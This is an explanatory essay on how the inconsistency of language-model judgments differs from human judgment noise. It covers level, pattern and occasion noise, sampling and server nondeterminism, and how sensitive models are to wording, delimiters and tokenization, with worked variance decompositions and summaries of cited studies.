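# How Machine Inconsistency Differs in Kind from Human Judgment Noise

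## Human judgment noise and the ways a model's answers vary

In the study of judgment, noise is unwanted variation in judgments that should be identical. Two underwriters at the same insurance company may set different premiums for the same risk, and a doctor may read the same scan in March and in June and report different findings. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some similar work, such as labeling texts, grading other models' answers and proposing remedies for complaints. Their answers vary too, and a common claim is that they vary in a way that people do not. Whether this difference is one of kind or only of amount matters in practice, because institutions contain human noise with methods, such as second opinions and written guidelines, that rest on assumptions about how people vary.

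Most of the vocabulary comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In their summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein use two teams of shooters to distinguish noise from bias. One team's shots all land below and to the left of the bullseye, which illustrates bias, an error in a consistent direction. The other team's shots are scattered all over the target, which illustrates noise.

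Suppose the right premium for a policy is $10,000 and four underwriters quote $9,000, $11,000, $13,000 and $15,000. Their average is $12,000, so the group has a bias of $2,000. The quotes deviate from that average by −3, −1, +1 and +3 (in thousands). The mean of the squared deviations is 5, and noise is its square root, about $2,240. The errors relative to the right premium are −1, +1, +3 and +5, and the mean of their squares is 9, which equals 2² + 5. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies the book to radiation oncology, gives the general identity as mean squared error = bias² + noise². Reducing noise therefore reduces error even if the bias stays the same. An auditor can also measure noise without knowing the right answer, because the scatter of the four quotes doesn't depend on the right premium.

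Level noise is variation in how severe or lenient judges are on average. For example, one judge may generally give longer sentences than a colleague, and one oncologist may usually mark a larger area for radiation than another. In a study of criminal sentencing that Sibony and Sunstein cite, the average sentence was seven years and the difference between two randomly chosen judges was 3.5 years. Differences in severity explain only part of such a gap, because judges can also disagree about which defendants deserve longer sentences.

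That disagreement is pattern noise, the variation that comes from a judge's lasting, individual reactions to particular cases. Two judges who rank the same ten files by the punishment deserved will produce different orders. A generally lenient judge may be hard on repeat offenders, and a severe one may be easier on a certain kind of defendant. Sibony and Sunstein say this is often the largest source of noise, and they trace it to values and tastes that people ordinarily welcome in one another. A review of medical studies, *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, likewise found that pattern and level noise predominated, and that lasting pattern noise was greater than variation from one occasion to the next.

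Occasion noise is variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times. Its usual causes are unrelated to the case. Sibony and Sunstein mention tiredness, bad mood and hurry, and the medical review adds decision fatigue and the order in which information arrives. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* reports a view that ties occasion noise to fast, intuitive thinking, which mood and recent experience can influence. The case a judge has just closed would be part of that experience. Sibony said in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly that sentences also vary with the temperature outside.

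The components add up in squares, as bias and noise do. *Precision in the Face of Noise* gives the total for a group of judges as level noise² + pattern noise² and counts occasion noise within pattern noise. It is clearer to separate the two and use "pattern noise" only for the part that lasts, because only that part makes a judge predictable to those who know her. The total is often large. In the McKinsey interview, Sibony said that about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's actual performance and the rest is noise of all three sorts. People in charge also tend to underestimate the noise. Kahneman told Issues in Science and Technology (2022) that when he asked insurance executives how far two of their underwriters would differ on the same case, the most frequent answer was 10%. Sibony and Sunstein put the noise among underwriters at five times what executives expected.

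### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a part of one; spaces and punctuation marks count as well. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens. The prompt is the whole text given to the model, with its instructions, examples and layout. From these tokens the model computes a raw score for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

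pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-service system has received the words "refund order please" and has only four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 19.125. Dividing each by that sum gives the table's column for that temperature.

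| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Software can pick a token from such a column in two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so this system would look up the order every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the system would do something other than look up the order in about 36 runs out of 100, including about two in which it would deny the request. Doubling the temperature would raise the denials to about eight. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero because it would require dividing by zero, so software that offers the setting usually switches to greedy or nearly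 greedy decoding.

The model then adds the chosen token to the text and computes new scores from the longer text, so a small difference between two runs can grow. Once one run has produced "deny", the model chooses every later token in that run based on text that includes the refusal, and the two runs may never converge again.

### Three sources of variation

Sampling is the most obvious source of variation in a model's answers and the easiest to remove. The random draw normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. An operator can remove this variation by fixing the seed or decoding greedily, as long as the rest of the computation stays the same.

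The hardware and software that serve a model can also make its answers vary. Computers store the numbers inside a model to limited precision, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 100.8, which rounds to 101. Providers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first. In an analysis that the developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the company Thinking Machines Lab attributes irreproducible answers mainly to changes in batch size, which varies with the load on the server from moment to moment. Willison also links to the code for the analysis.

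*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a single prompt, run through the small open model Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, first alone and then in four different batches. The answer diverged from the solo answer at the 58th token in a batch of eight identical prompts, but matched it in the three larger batches. One prompt can show that this happens, but not how often. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured a rate by using four commercial models to judge other models' answers, with each model's version fixed and the temperature set to zero, and running every comparison ten times. The flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes, ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across the four judges. Ayyagari hypothesizes that rounding causes the flips but did not isolate it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*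 (2025) comes closer to isolating it. Across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% when the computation used a 16-bit number format. The variation almost disappeared with a 32-bit format.

The remaining source is the form of the input. A small change to the prompt that leaves the case it describes the same is called a perturbation, and it is meaning-preserving if the right answer also stays the same. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added surface noise of the kind found in social-media posts to texts that model judges had to assess. Colloquial particles flipped about 12% of the verdicts of a Llama model. This model decoded greedily on the researchers' own machines, so the change in the text alone produced the flips. For a GPT model, single types of noise gave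 flip rates near 2%. That is within the range Ayyagari measured for repeating the same text unchanged, so a study of wording can easily mistake variation from the servers for an effect of wording. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), in which models decide on complaints written in the voices of different personas, guards against this by measuring each source separately. It re-scored 1,000 identical texts, tried all six orders of the answer options and used two independent paraphrases of each version.

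Part of the scheme for human judgment noise also applies to machines. *Machine individuality* (2026) treats different language models as psychologists treat different people. It splits the variation in their ratings of words into a consensus shared by all models, an offset for each model, each model's reaction to particular words, and a residual. The offset corresponds to level noise and the model-by-word reaction to pattern noise. But an organisation that uses one model runs many copies of it, and copies of one version have the same weights, the numbers learned in training, so they do not differ in temperament. Sampling resembles occasion noise fairly closely. Variation with the form of the input fits neither occasion noise nor pattern noise well, because a given text may produce the same odd verdict every time, as a lasting trait would, but the oddity comes from the wording rather than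 the case.

### The view that algorithms are free of noise

Before language models came into wide use, the leading writers on noise regarded algorithms as the cure for it. In remarks at a 2017 conference, published as *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019), Kahneman called people "very noisy" and predicted that a program that had observed a person's choices would choose better than the person "because it will be noise free." His evidence was an old finding about clinicians. If researchers fit a simple equation to a clinician's many predictions of some outcome, rather than to the outcomes themselves, the equation predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does. Better knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because the equation contains only the clinician's own way of weighing the evidence, including any consistent errors. The equation leaves out the clinician's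 inconsistency in applying those weights, and Kahneman concluded that noise limits human performance more than bias does.

He repeated the point at a conference in New York in 2018. Relihan, in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, quotes him: "You present them the same problem twice, and you get the same output." Sibony and Sunstein called algorithms in general "noise-free" because the same inputs should produce the same outputs. Sunstein wrote in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms eliminate noise, and in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, he described an algorithm for bail decisions as "not at all noisy." The gain he had in mind was that the strictest bail judges could have kept the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people, if they had been strict only with the riskiest defendants.

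For the algorithms these authors meant, the claim was right, and a made-up example shows why. Let a risk score be three points for each missed court date plus two for each pending charge. A defendant with one missed date and two pending charges scores 7. A clerk can run the calculation on any computer, on a busy day or a quiet one, and the score is 7. This much is repeatability. The formula has a second property, easier to overlook: its input is a row of coded data, and the coding discards everything else in the file. A rambling police report and a terse one, with or without spelling mistakes, yield the same two numbers. One case therefore has one input. (Two clerks may code the same file differently, but then the noise is theirs and arises before the formula comes in.)

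A language model that reads free text can give different answers to the same problem for two reasons. The first is that sampling and the servers can change its answer even when the input is identical. Engineers can remove most of this variation with greedy decoding, controlled batches and more precise arithmetic. The second is that the same problem can be written in countless ways, and those measures don't address this. When Kahneman spoke of presenting "the same problem twice," the problem and the input were the same thing, but for a model that reads prose, each wording is a different input. If two defendants have equivalent cases, a perfectly repeatable model may still give one answer to a rambling report and another to a terse one, and for the defendants that difference is noise in the full sense of the word. An organisation could recover something like a guarantee that the same case gets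 the same answer by forcing every case into a fixed form before the model sees it, but whoever fills in the form would then have to do the hard part, turning a messy file into coded facts.

### Four claimed differences and a test

The claim that machine inconsistency differs in kind from human noise combines four claims. The first is that people's judgments vary with mood, fatigue and the last case they saw, whereas models' answers change with spaces, separators and typing errors that a human reader passes over. The second is that human noise is easier to predict. A hospital can guess that its staff will do worse at the end of a night shift, but on this view nobody can say in advance which change to a prompt will alter the answer. The third is that people hesitate and sometimes admit that a case could go either way, while a model gives a reversed verdict in the same assured tone as the original;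 Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue along these lines in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025). The fourth is that models share their errors, since ten copies of one model are said to make the same mistake where ten doctors would make partly different ones.

All four claims compare models with people, so evidence about models alone cannot establish them. The evidence about people also needs checking, and it does not always favor them. The executives who expected a 10% difference between their underwriters predicted the noise in their own company no better than a model is supposed to predict its own.

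A comparison also needs a standard for what counts as a difference in kind. A workable standard is that the difference would remain even if people and models varied by the same amount, and that because of it, some inference or remedy that is sound for people is unsound for models.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on groups of people who had labelled the same items. The researchers replaced one person at a time with a language model and tested whether agreement within the group stayed inside a set margin. It did for film ratings (p = 0.004, where a small value supports equivalence), but they could not show this for statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155). A model that passes this test disagrees with people about as much as they disagree with one another, but its reasons for disagreeing could still be quite different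 from theirs.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that model judges at a temperature of 1 agreed with themselves 86% of the time, and compares this with human agreement rates of 81% and 66% from earlier work. The model figure measures one judge's agreement with itself, so it reflects only occasion noise, while level and pattern noise also reduce agreement between people. The 76% agreement between different models is a closer match for the human figures, and it falls between them.

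Without the first condition, any large gap in flip rates would count as a difference in kind. Checking one file in fifty may be enough for a judge whose answers change on 0.1% of cases and far too little for one whose answers change on 10%, but that is true whether the judge is a person or a program, and the next version of the program may close the gap. Without the second, every fact about silicon and neurons would count, whether or not it changed what anyone should do. Fatigue is a small example that meets both conditions. A court that finds its judges erratic late in the day can shorten the sitting, because tiredness is one of the causes, but a rest would not help an equally erratic model.

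## Variation redrawn on each occasion and variation fixed by the exact text

A bank clerk reads the same loan file 100 times, far enough apart that she doesn't remember it, and approves it 70 times. A language model with greedy decoding reads the same file in 20 equivalent wordings and approves it in 14. Whenever the bank enters one of those wordings again, the model gives the same answer. If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both the clerk and the model, so the two are equally noisy.

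Giving the clerk the same file repeatedly reveals the full variance of 0.21, because the clerk's variation is occasion noise, which is redrawn at each sitting. Running the model repeatedly on one wording gives a variance of 0, because with greedy decoding and identical arithmetic, the exact text determines the answer. An auditor could conclude from this result that the model is perfectly consistent, although its answer may still change when the wording does.

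### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, separates the two kinds of variation. For an answer Y and a wording w drawn at random from a stock of equivalent wordings,

Var(Y) = Var_w(E[Y | w]) + E_w[Var(Y | w)]

Here E[Y | w] is the average answer over many runs on wording w. The first term measures how much these averages differ between wordings. The second is the variance among repeated runs on one wording, averaged over all wordings.

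If the file's wording doesn't affect the clerk, her average is 0.7 for every wording and the first term is zero. The greedy model's average is 1 for 14 wordings and 0 for the other six, so all its variance is in the first term. A model that samples its tokens can fall between the two. For example, it might approve ten of the wordings with probability 0.9 and the other ten with probability 0.5. Its averages are then 0.2 above or below 0.7, so the variance between wordings is 0.04. The average variance within a wording is 0.17, the mean of 0.09 and 0.25.

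| Judge | Between wordings | Within a wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Model, greedy decoding | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Model, sampling | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

*Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to prompt changes, applies the same law with a third term for differences in difficulty between test items.

The split determines which kind of averaging helps. If the bank draws N wordings at random, runs each one M times and averages the answers, the variance of that average is

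between / N + within / (N × M)

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a formula of this form for prompts and sampled responses. Repeating a wording raises M and shrinks only the second part, while adding wordings shrinks both. Suppose the bank can make twenty runs. For the greedy model, twenty runs on one wording leave the variance at 0.21, while one run on each of twenty random wordings cuts it to 0.0105. For the sampling model, the figures are 0.0485 and 0.0105. The clerk's variance falls to 0.0105 either way. For a fixed number of runs, using a new wording each time is never worse than repeating one and is often much better. However, the average only approaches the judge's typical answer, which may be wrong.

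*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested this kind of planning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. With the same budget, running each question three times in a single wording produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of adding more questions first and then more wordings.

### What repeating and rewording reveal in practice

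One model in a survey experiment behaved much like the greedy loan model. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from an international values survey to twelve models. They ran one wording of the instructions ten times and also tried 30 wordings, which combined three tones with small changes in how they described the respondent, such as "average" or "typical" person. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers did not vary across repeats. But when asked how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 1 to 10, it gave an answer other than its most common one for 25 of 29 wordings. The lack of variation across repeats should be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers ran this model at deterministic settings and describe its repeat variation as a lower bound. A few rewordings, such as "world citizen" for the respondent, might also give a person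 some reason to answer differently.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) compared wordings that were closer to equivalent. Liu wrote 20 prompts for the same task, ten formal and ten conversational, with identical formatting, and ran them at temperature zero. The task was to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a person or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and that of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B from 39.2% to 75.6%. On average, two prompts led GPT-4o mini to the same label for about 71% of the questions. Agreement rose to nearly 90% between majority votes over five prompts, and to 95% between votes over ten. Two random sets of ten from the same 20 prompts share five on average, so overlap may account for some of the 95%. Voting over repeated runs of one prompt would have raised agreement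 very little at temperature zero.

In Liu's second task, the models rated the truth of 1,200 statements from PolitiFact on a six-step scale, and they looked far steadier. With partial credit for near misses, GPT-4o mini's score stayed between 0.755 and 0.770 across all 20 prompts. Liu attributes this to factual knowledge anchoring the answers. Many individual ratings still changed with the prompt, however. Depending on the pair, two prompts produced the same label for just 46% to 71% of the statements.

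The same caution applies to Messing's variance shares. In a safety benchmark where models judged 141 responses, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, wording accounted for 2.7%, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. These results are evidence that wording doesn't always matter a great deal, but they concern the average over all items, in which reversals in opposite directions cancel out. A bank's approval rate could stay the same after a prompt was reworded, even if different applicants got the loans.

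*The Coin Flip Judge?* used both a repeat test and a rewording test, but neither measured exactly what its name suggests. In the repeat test, two OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each at a temperature of 1. Overall, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict, and a minority of tasks caused most of these. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while the worst task reached 56% (more than half is possible because judges could also declare a tie). At temperature zero, the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remaining variation to the servers, but it shuffled which answer came first, so the repeats weren't identical texts. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict went to the first answer in 21 of the 29 tasks, so part of the apparent repeat variation may be a fixed reaction to order.

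For the rewording test, the judges assessed ten of the tasks under two equivalent prompt templates, with 20 runs for each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 comparisons. In this test, variation redrawn on each run could be mistaken for an effect of wording, because an almost evenly split judge can produce different majorities in two batches of 20 runs under the same template. A second batch under the first template would show how many of the five reversals the wording caused.

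The balance between the two parts also depends on what researchers measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs per prompt. The prompt explained 36.4% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and repeated runs explained 10.6%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4.2% and 33.7%. Only four of the ten prompts were minor edits, such as a paraphrase or added typing errors. Others gave the model an example or a creative persona, so the 36.4% includes the intended effects of different instructions.

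### Depression ratings that repeat almost perfectly

The most detailed evidence on fixed variation comes from psychiatry. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, had models rate 189 interviewed people on an eight-item depression questionnaire that the participants had also completed themselves. Scores run from 0 to 24, and 10 or more counts as a positive screen. Lin combined 11 open models with five instructions and with choices about the transcript, the answer format and the scoring to make 880 raters. Lin calculated each score from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, without sampling. In a check on 500 screening decisions, rerunning the prompts changed one.

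Almost all the variation therefore lay between raters. Lin split the variance in the scores of 330 interviews and found that the choice of model explained 30.0%, while stable differences between participants explained only 10.5%. Variance from the choice of model is what research on human judgment calls level noise. Another 8.1% came from models scoring particular participants differently, which resembles pattern noise. In a second set of 86 interviews, the choice of model explained 26.2% of the variance and differences between participants explained 13.0%.

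The interaction between the model and the answer format accounted for a further 15.8%, meaning that changing the format shifted different models' scores by different amounts. The formats were the digits 0 to 3, the letters A to D running from "not at all" to "nearly every day," and the same letters in reverse. Reversing the letters changed 20% of screening decisions in the median comparison, although the interview and the symptoms stayed the same. The share of participants screened positive moved by a median of 21 percentage points across models, and by as much as 85. A clinic that tested one of these models by running every interview twice in the same format would detect almost none of this variation.

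An operator can measure fixed variation once and correct for it. Before any correction, two randomly chosen raters that ranked participants acceptably gave opposite screening decisions for 40% of them. Lin used the questionnaire results of 40 participants to reset each rater's threshold so that the rater flagged about the right share of people. On the remaining participants, accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement fell to 20%. The raters still disagreed because they ranked people differently, which a new threshold doesn't change. A one-time correction wouldn't work for the clerk's mood, because it changes from one sitting to the next.

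A correction can fail when the material changes. Lin took the average errors measured in the first interviews and subtracted them from scores on the second set, where software had produced the transcripts. The typical rater then flagged 23% of participants, although 34% had screened positive on the questionnaire. The study covers only open models of up to 21 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning, and larger models may do better. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study doesn't show how the models' disagreement compares with people's.

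### Redrawn variation in models

The sharp contrast between the clerk and the model depends on greedy decoding. Raising the temperature makes each run a new draw, which can move variance from between wordings to within a wording without reducing the total. Suppose a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.52 under one wording and 0.48 under another, and the rest to "reject." With greedy decoding it always approves under the first wording and always rejects under the second, so the variance is 0.25, all of it between wordings. With sampling at a temperature of 1, it approves about 52% of the time under the first wording and 48% under the second. The total variance is still 0.25, but 0.2496 of it is now within a wording.

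As Messing points out, greedy decoding hides a model's underlying uncertainty. If "approve" had a probability of 0.9 under every wording, greedy decoding would remove real variation, reducing the variance from 0.09 to zero. When answers are nearly tied, it mainly prevents the variation from showing up when the same prompt is repeated. Unlike a clerk, a model therefore has a setting that partly determines whether its variation is redrawn on each run or fixed by the exact text.

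Servers add redrawn variation even at temperature zero, because rounding depends on batch size. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines measured the effect on long answers by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The runs produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City." Both are true, so the number of different texts can overstate the number of different verdicts. After the engineers replaced the routines whose arithmetic changed with batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. The replacement routines were slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of them and 26 seconds with the standard software.

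This computation is deterministic, so if the server received exactly the same set of requests from all its users, it would produce the same outputs. The outputs seem random to an individual user because he can't observe or control other people's requests. Variation that is fixed given everything on the server is therefore redrawn on each occasion from the view of someone who knows only one prompt.

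When models sample, their repeated answers can vary much as people's do. When people estimate the probability of the same event more than once, their estimates vary most near 0.5 and least near 0 or 1, so variance plotted against the mean forms an upside-down U. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found the same shape in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They asked each model five times, at a temperature of 1, for the probabilities of events such as rain on a random day in England or Greece leaving the European Union, alone and in combinations. The models with more parameters varied less.

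They compare the result with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. According to this theory, a person imagines N instances, each of which contains the event with probability θ, and combines the count with a prior expectation of strength β that pulls estimates toward 0.5. The variance of repeated estimates is then

N × θ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)²

With N = 10 and β = 1, this gives 0.0174 for an event with θ = 0.5 and 0.0063 for one with θ = 0.9. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training a model to predict the next word leads it to do something similar to this inference.

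The resemblance is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so answers that average close to either end have little room to vary. If the mean is m, the variance can't exceed m(1 − m), and a graph of that limit against m is an upside-down U. Many different processes would therefore produce a similar curve. Five repeats also give only a rough estimate of each variance. The finding does show that a model's variation can look like a person's.

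### Stable variation in people

People also vary in ways that no repeat test would find. One clerk may always approve applicants with irregular incomes, while another always rejects them. Each gives the same answer every time, so the bank can discover this difference, called pattern noise, only by giving both clerks the same file. Lin cites a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed after watching the same videotaped interviews. Psychiatry responded with explicit criteria and structured interviews, which are attempts to standardize how the person judging reads a case.

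Fixed responses are therefore not unique to machines, and what triggers a response matters more than whether it is fixed. A clerk who objects to irregular incomes will do so however the applicant describes his income, and colleagues who know her can expect it. The model in the loan example does not respond consistently to the applicant, since it approves him under one description and rejects him under another. The example assumes that the clerk ignores wording, though real clerks may not.

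An applicant who writes his own letter without knowing which wordings lead to rejection faces a 30% risk with either judge, so for him the model's fixed answer is as much a matter of luck as the clerk's mood. After a rejection, he has a 70% chance of approval if the clerk reviews the unchanged file in another sitting, but none if the bank runs it through the greedy model again, even though 14 of the 19 other wordings would get him the loan. A bank that handles appeals by rerunning the same text will uphold every rejection that the wording caused.

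## How spaces, separators and typing errors change a model's answer

Unlike the rewordings in the loan example, some changes that affect a model's answer leave every word in place. Many prompts include a few solved examples before the actual question to show the model what sort of answer to give. Prompt writers often separate these examples with a new line, but a comma, a semicolon or a vertical bar would separate them just as well. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 such delimiters and changed nothing else in the prompt.

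They tested five models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and commonsense-QA (everyday knowledge). They tested GPT-4o only on MMLU. The table gives the spread, the difference in percentage points between a model's accuracy with its best delimiter and with its worst.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | commonsense-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
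| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | – | – |

Gemma 2 answered 60.2% of the MMLU questions correctly when an exclamation mark separated the examples in the prompt, and 30.8% when a question mark did. Guessing among the four options would get about 25%. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with a question mark.

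A spread is the gap between the best and worst of 30 separators, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. Without the question mark and the colon, GPT-4o's spread shrinks from 45.6 points to 17.6. On commonsense-QA, Gemma 2 scored between 79.0% and 81.4% with 29 of the separators and 65.0% with a question mark. The question mark may not be a neutral separator, because it comes right after an example's answer and can make that answer look doubtful. But this can't explain why the small Llama model scored 52.0% on MMLU with a new line and 33.7% with an ampersand.

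No delimiter suited every model. The exclamation mark gave Gemma, Qwen and the larger Llama their best MMLU scores, yet it was GPT-4o's third-worst. Among the three small models, Gemma leads with some characters and Qwen with others, but Llama never leads in the full MMLU results. These results support a weaker claim than Su and colleagues make when they say that the choice of delimiter can put any model first in a ranking.

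They also conclude that size doesn't make a model more robust, though their results are mixed. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters narrowed Llama's spread slightly on MMLU and by more than half on ARC-Challenge, but widened it on commonsense-QA.

To see what a delimiter does inside a prompt, the researchers used a simpler task, in which the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and the model has to return the value for one key. The small Llama model got between 0% and 95% of these right, depending on the delimiter. The researchers then compared a new line with a space by estimating how strongly each key in the prompt affected the output. The score for the right key was 25% higher with the new line. They call this an attention score, but their method, feature ablation, removes parts of the input and records how the output changes, so it measures influence rather than the model's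 internal attention weights. The result suggests that a poor delimiter makes it harder for the model to pick out the relevant entry, but it doesn't explain why a new line works better than a space.

Adding a line to the prompt that named the delimiter (the character separating the examples) raised the models' average accuracy. Averaged over all delimiters, Qwen's MMLU accuracy rose from 49.7% to 63.9%, and the small Llama's commonsense-QA accuracy rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. The spread between delimiters didn't always shrink. On commonsense-QA, it fell from 40.0 points to 17.9 for the larger Llama but grew from 29.1 to 46.4 for the small one, because the added line helped far more with some characters than with others. The small model's accuracy rose from 24.8% to 74.4% with a percent sign, but only from 24.2% to 28.0% with an underscore.

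The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations with randomly varied delimiters and found no consistent benefit. However, there was little sensitivity to remove. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations, the model's MMLU accuracy was between 57.0% and 58.1% with all 30 characters. The choice of delimiter can evidently have almost no effect on a model's accuracy, though it's unclear why this model was so much steadier than the larger ones.

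### From an extra space to a different answer

Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up the learned values that represent the token in all later computation. In many vocabularies, a common word and the space before it form a single token. Adding a space inside the word makes the tokenizer split the text differently, and a typing error can turn one token into several. Two prompts that differ by one character can therefore become token sequences that differ in several places.

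The model computes its representation of each token partly from the tokens before it, so the difference spreads through the prompt to the point where the answer begins. It can change the answer when the leading candidates have similar probabilities. In the loan example, where "approve" and "reject" have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, an extra space can reverse a greedy decision, but the same small shift would not change the answer if one option were far ahead.

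Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, isolated the role of tokens by changing how a prompt was split into tokens while keeping the text the same. A tokenizer may store "probable" as one token, but the tokens "prob" and "able" spell the same word if both are in its vocabulary. Normally, the tokenizer splits a given text in one standard way. The researchers replaced that split with random alternatives and had the model decode greedily from each.

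OLMo 2 7B, the open model that the researchers studied most closely, usually still carried out the right task when a prompt was split into tokens in an unfamiliar way, which suggests it had learned something about how its tokens are spelled. But it had not learned to treat all splits alike. Different splits of the same prompt led to different programs and different solutions to arithmetic problems, some correct and some wrong. On some problems, an unusual split led to a correct solution that repeated sampling from the standard split had missed. As training went on, the model's internal representations of differently split prompts moved closer to that of the standard version, except in the last layer, where the average gap grew. Under greedy decoding, then, the token sequence determines the answer, and the visible text matters because it normally determines the tokens.

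Tokenization explains how a small change enters the computation, but not why it should affect the choice between answers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) look for the reason in training. A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, and they argue that this training continues to influence it when people use it for something else. The form of a text helps predict what comes next. A page full of misspellings is more likely than an encyclopedia article to continue with another misspelling, so a model that ignored spelling would predict worse. But spelling should not affect a decision about whether to approve a loan.

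McCoy and colleagues tested their argument on tasks with exactly one right answer, where the likelihood of a text should not matter. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, even though the steps are the same. The likelihood of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in a common cipher, it succeeded with 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones.

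These results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models. The analysis also leaves out the later phase of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. That phase may weaken the effect. Jain and colleagues found that OLMo 2's success with unusual cuts rose sharply during this phase, although its success with the standard cut rose too.

Familiarity can't fully explain the delimiter results. Su and colleagues found that new lines made up 67% of the delimiters in a public set of training conversations, and the small Llama model did best with new lines on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. But Qwen and Gemma did better on MMLU with an exclamation mark. The 67% figure also comes from training data for a different family of models, OLMo 2.

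### Typing errors and padding in commercial models

*Brittlebench* (October 2026 version) extends the evidence to two commercial models released in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, alongside six open Llama and Qwen models. Its researchers altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests in four ways. Word-level changes include typing errors, extra spaces, and merged or split words. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds text such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrasing rewords the question.

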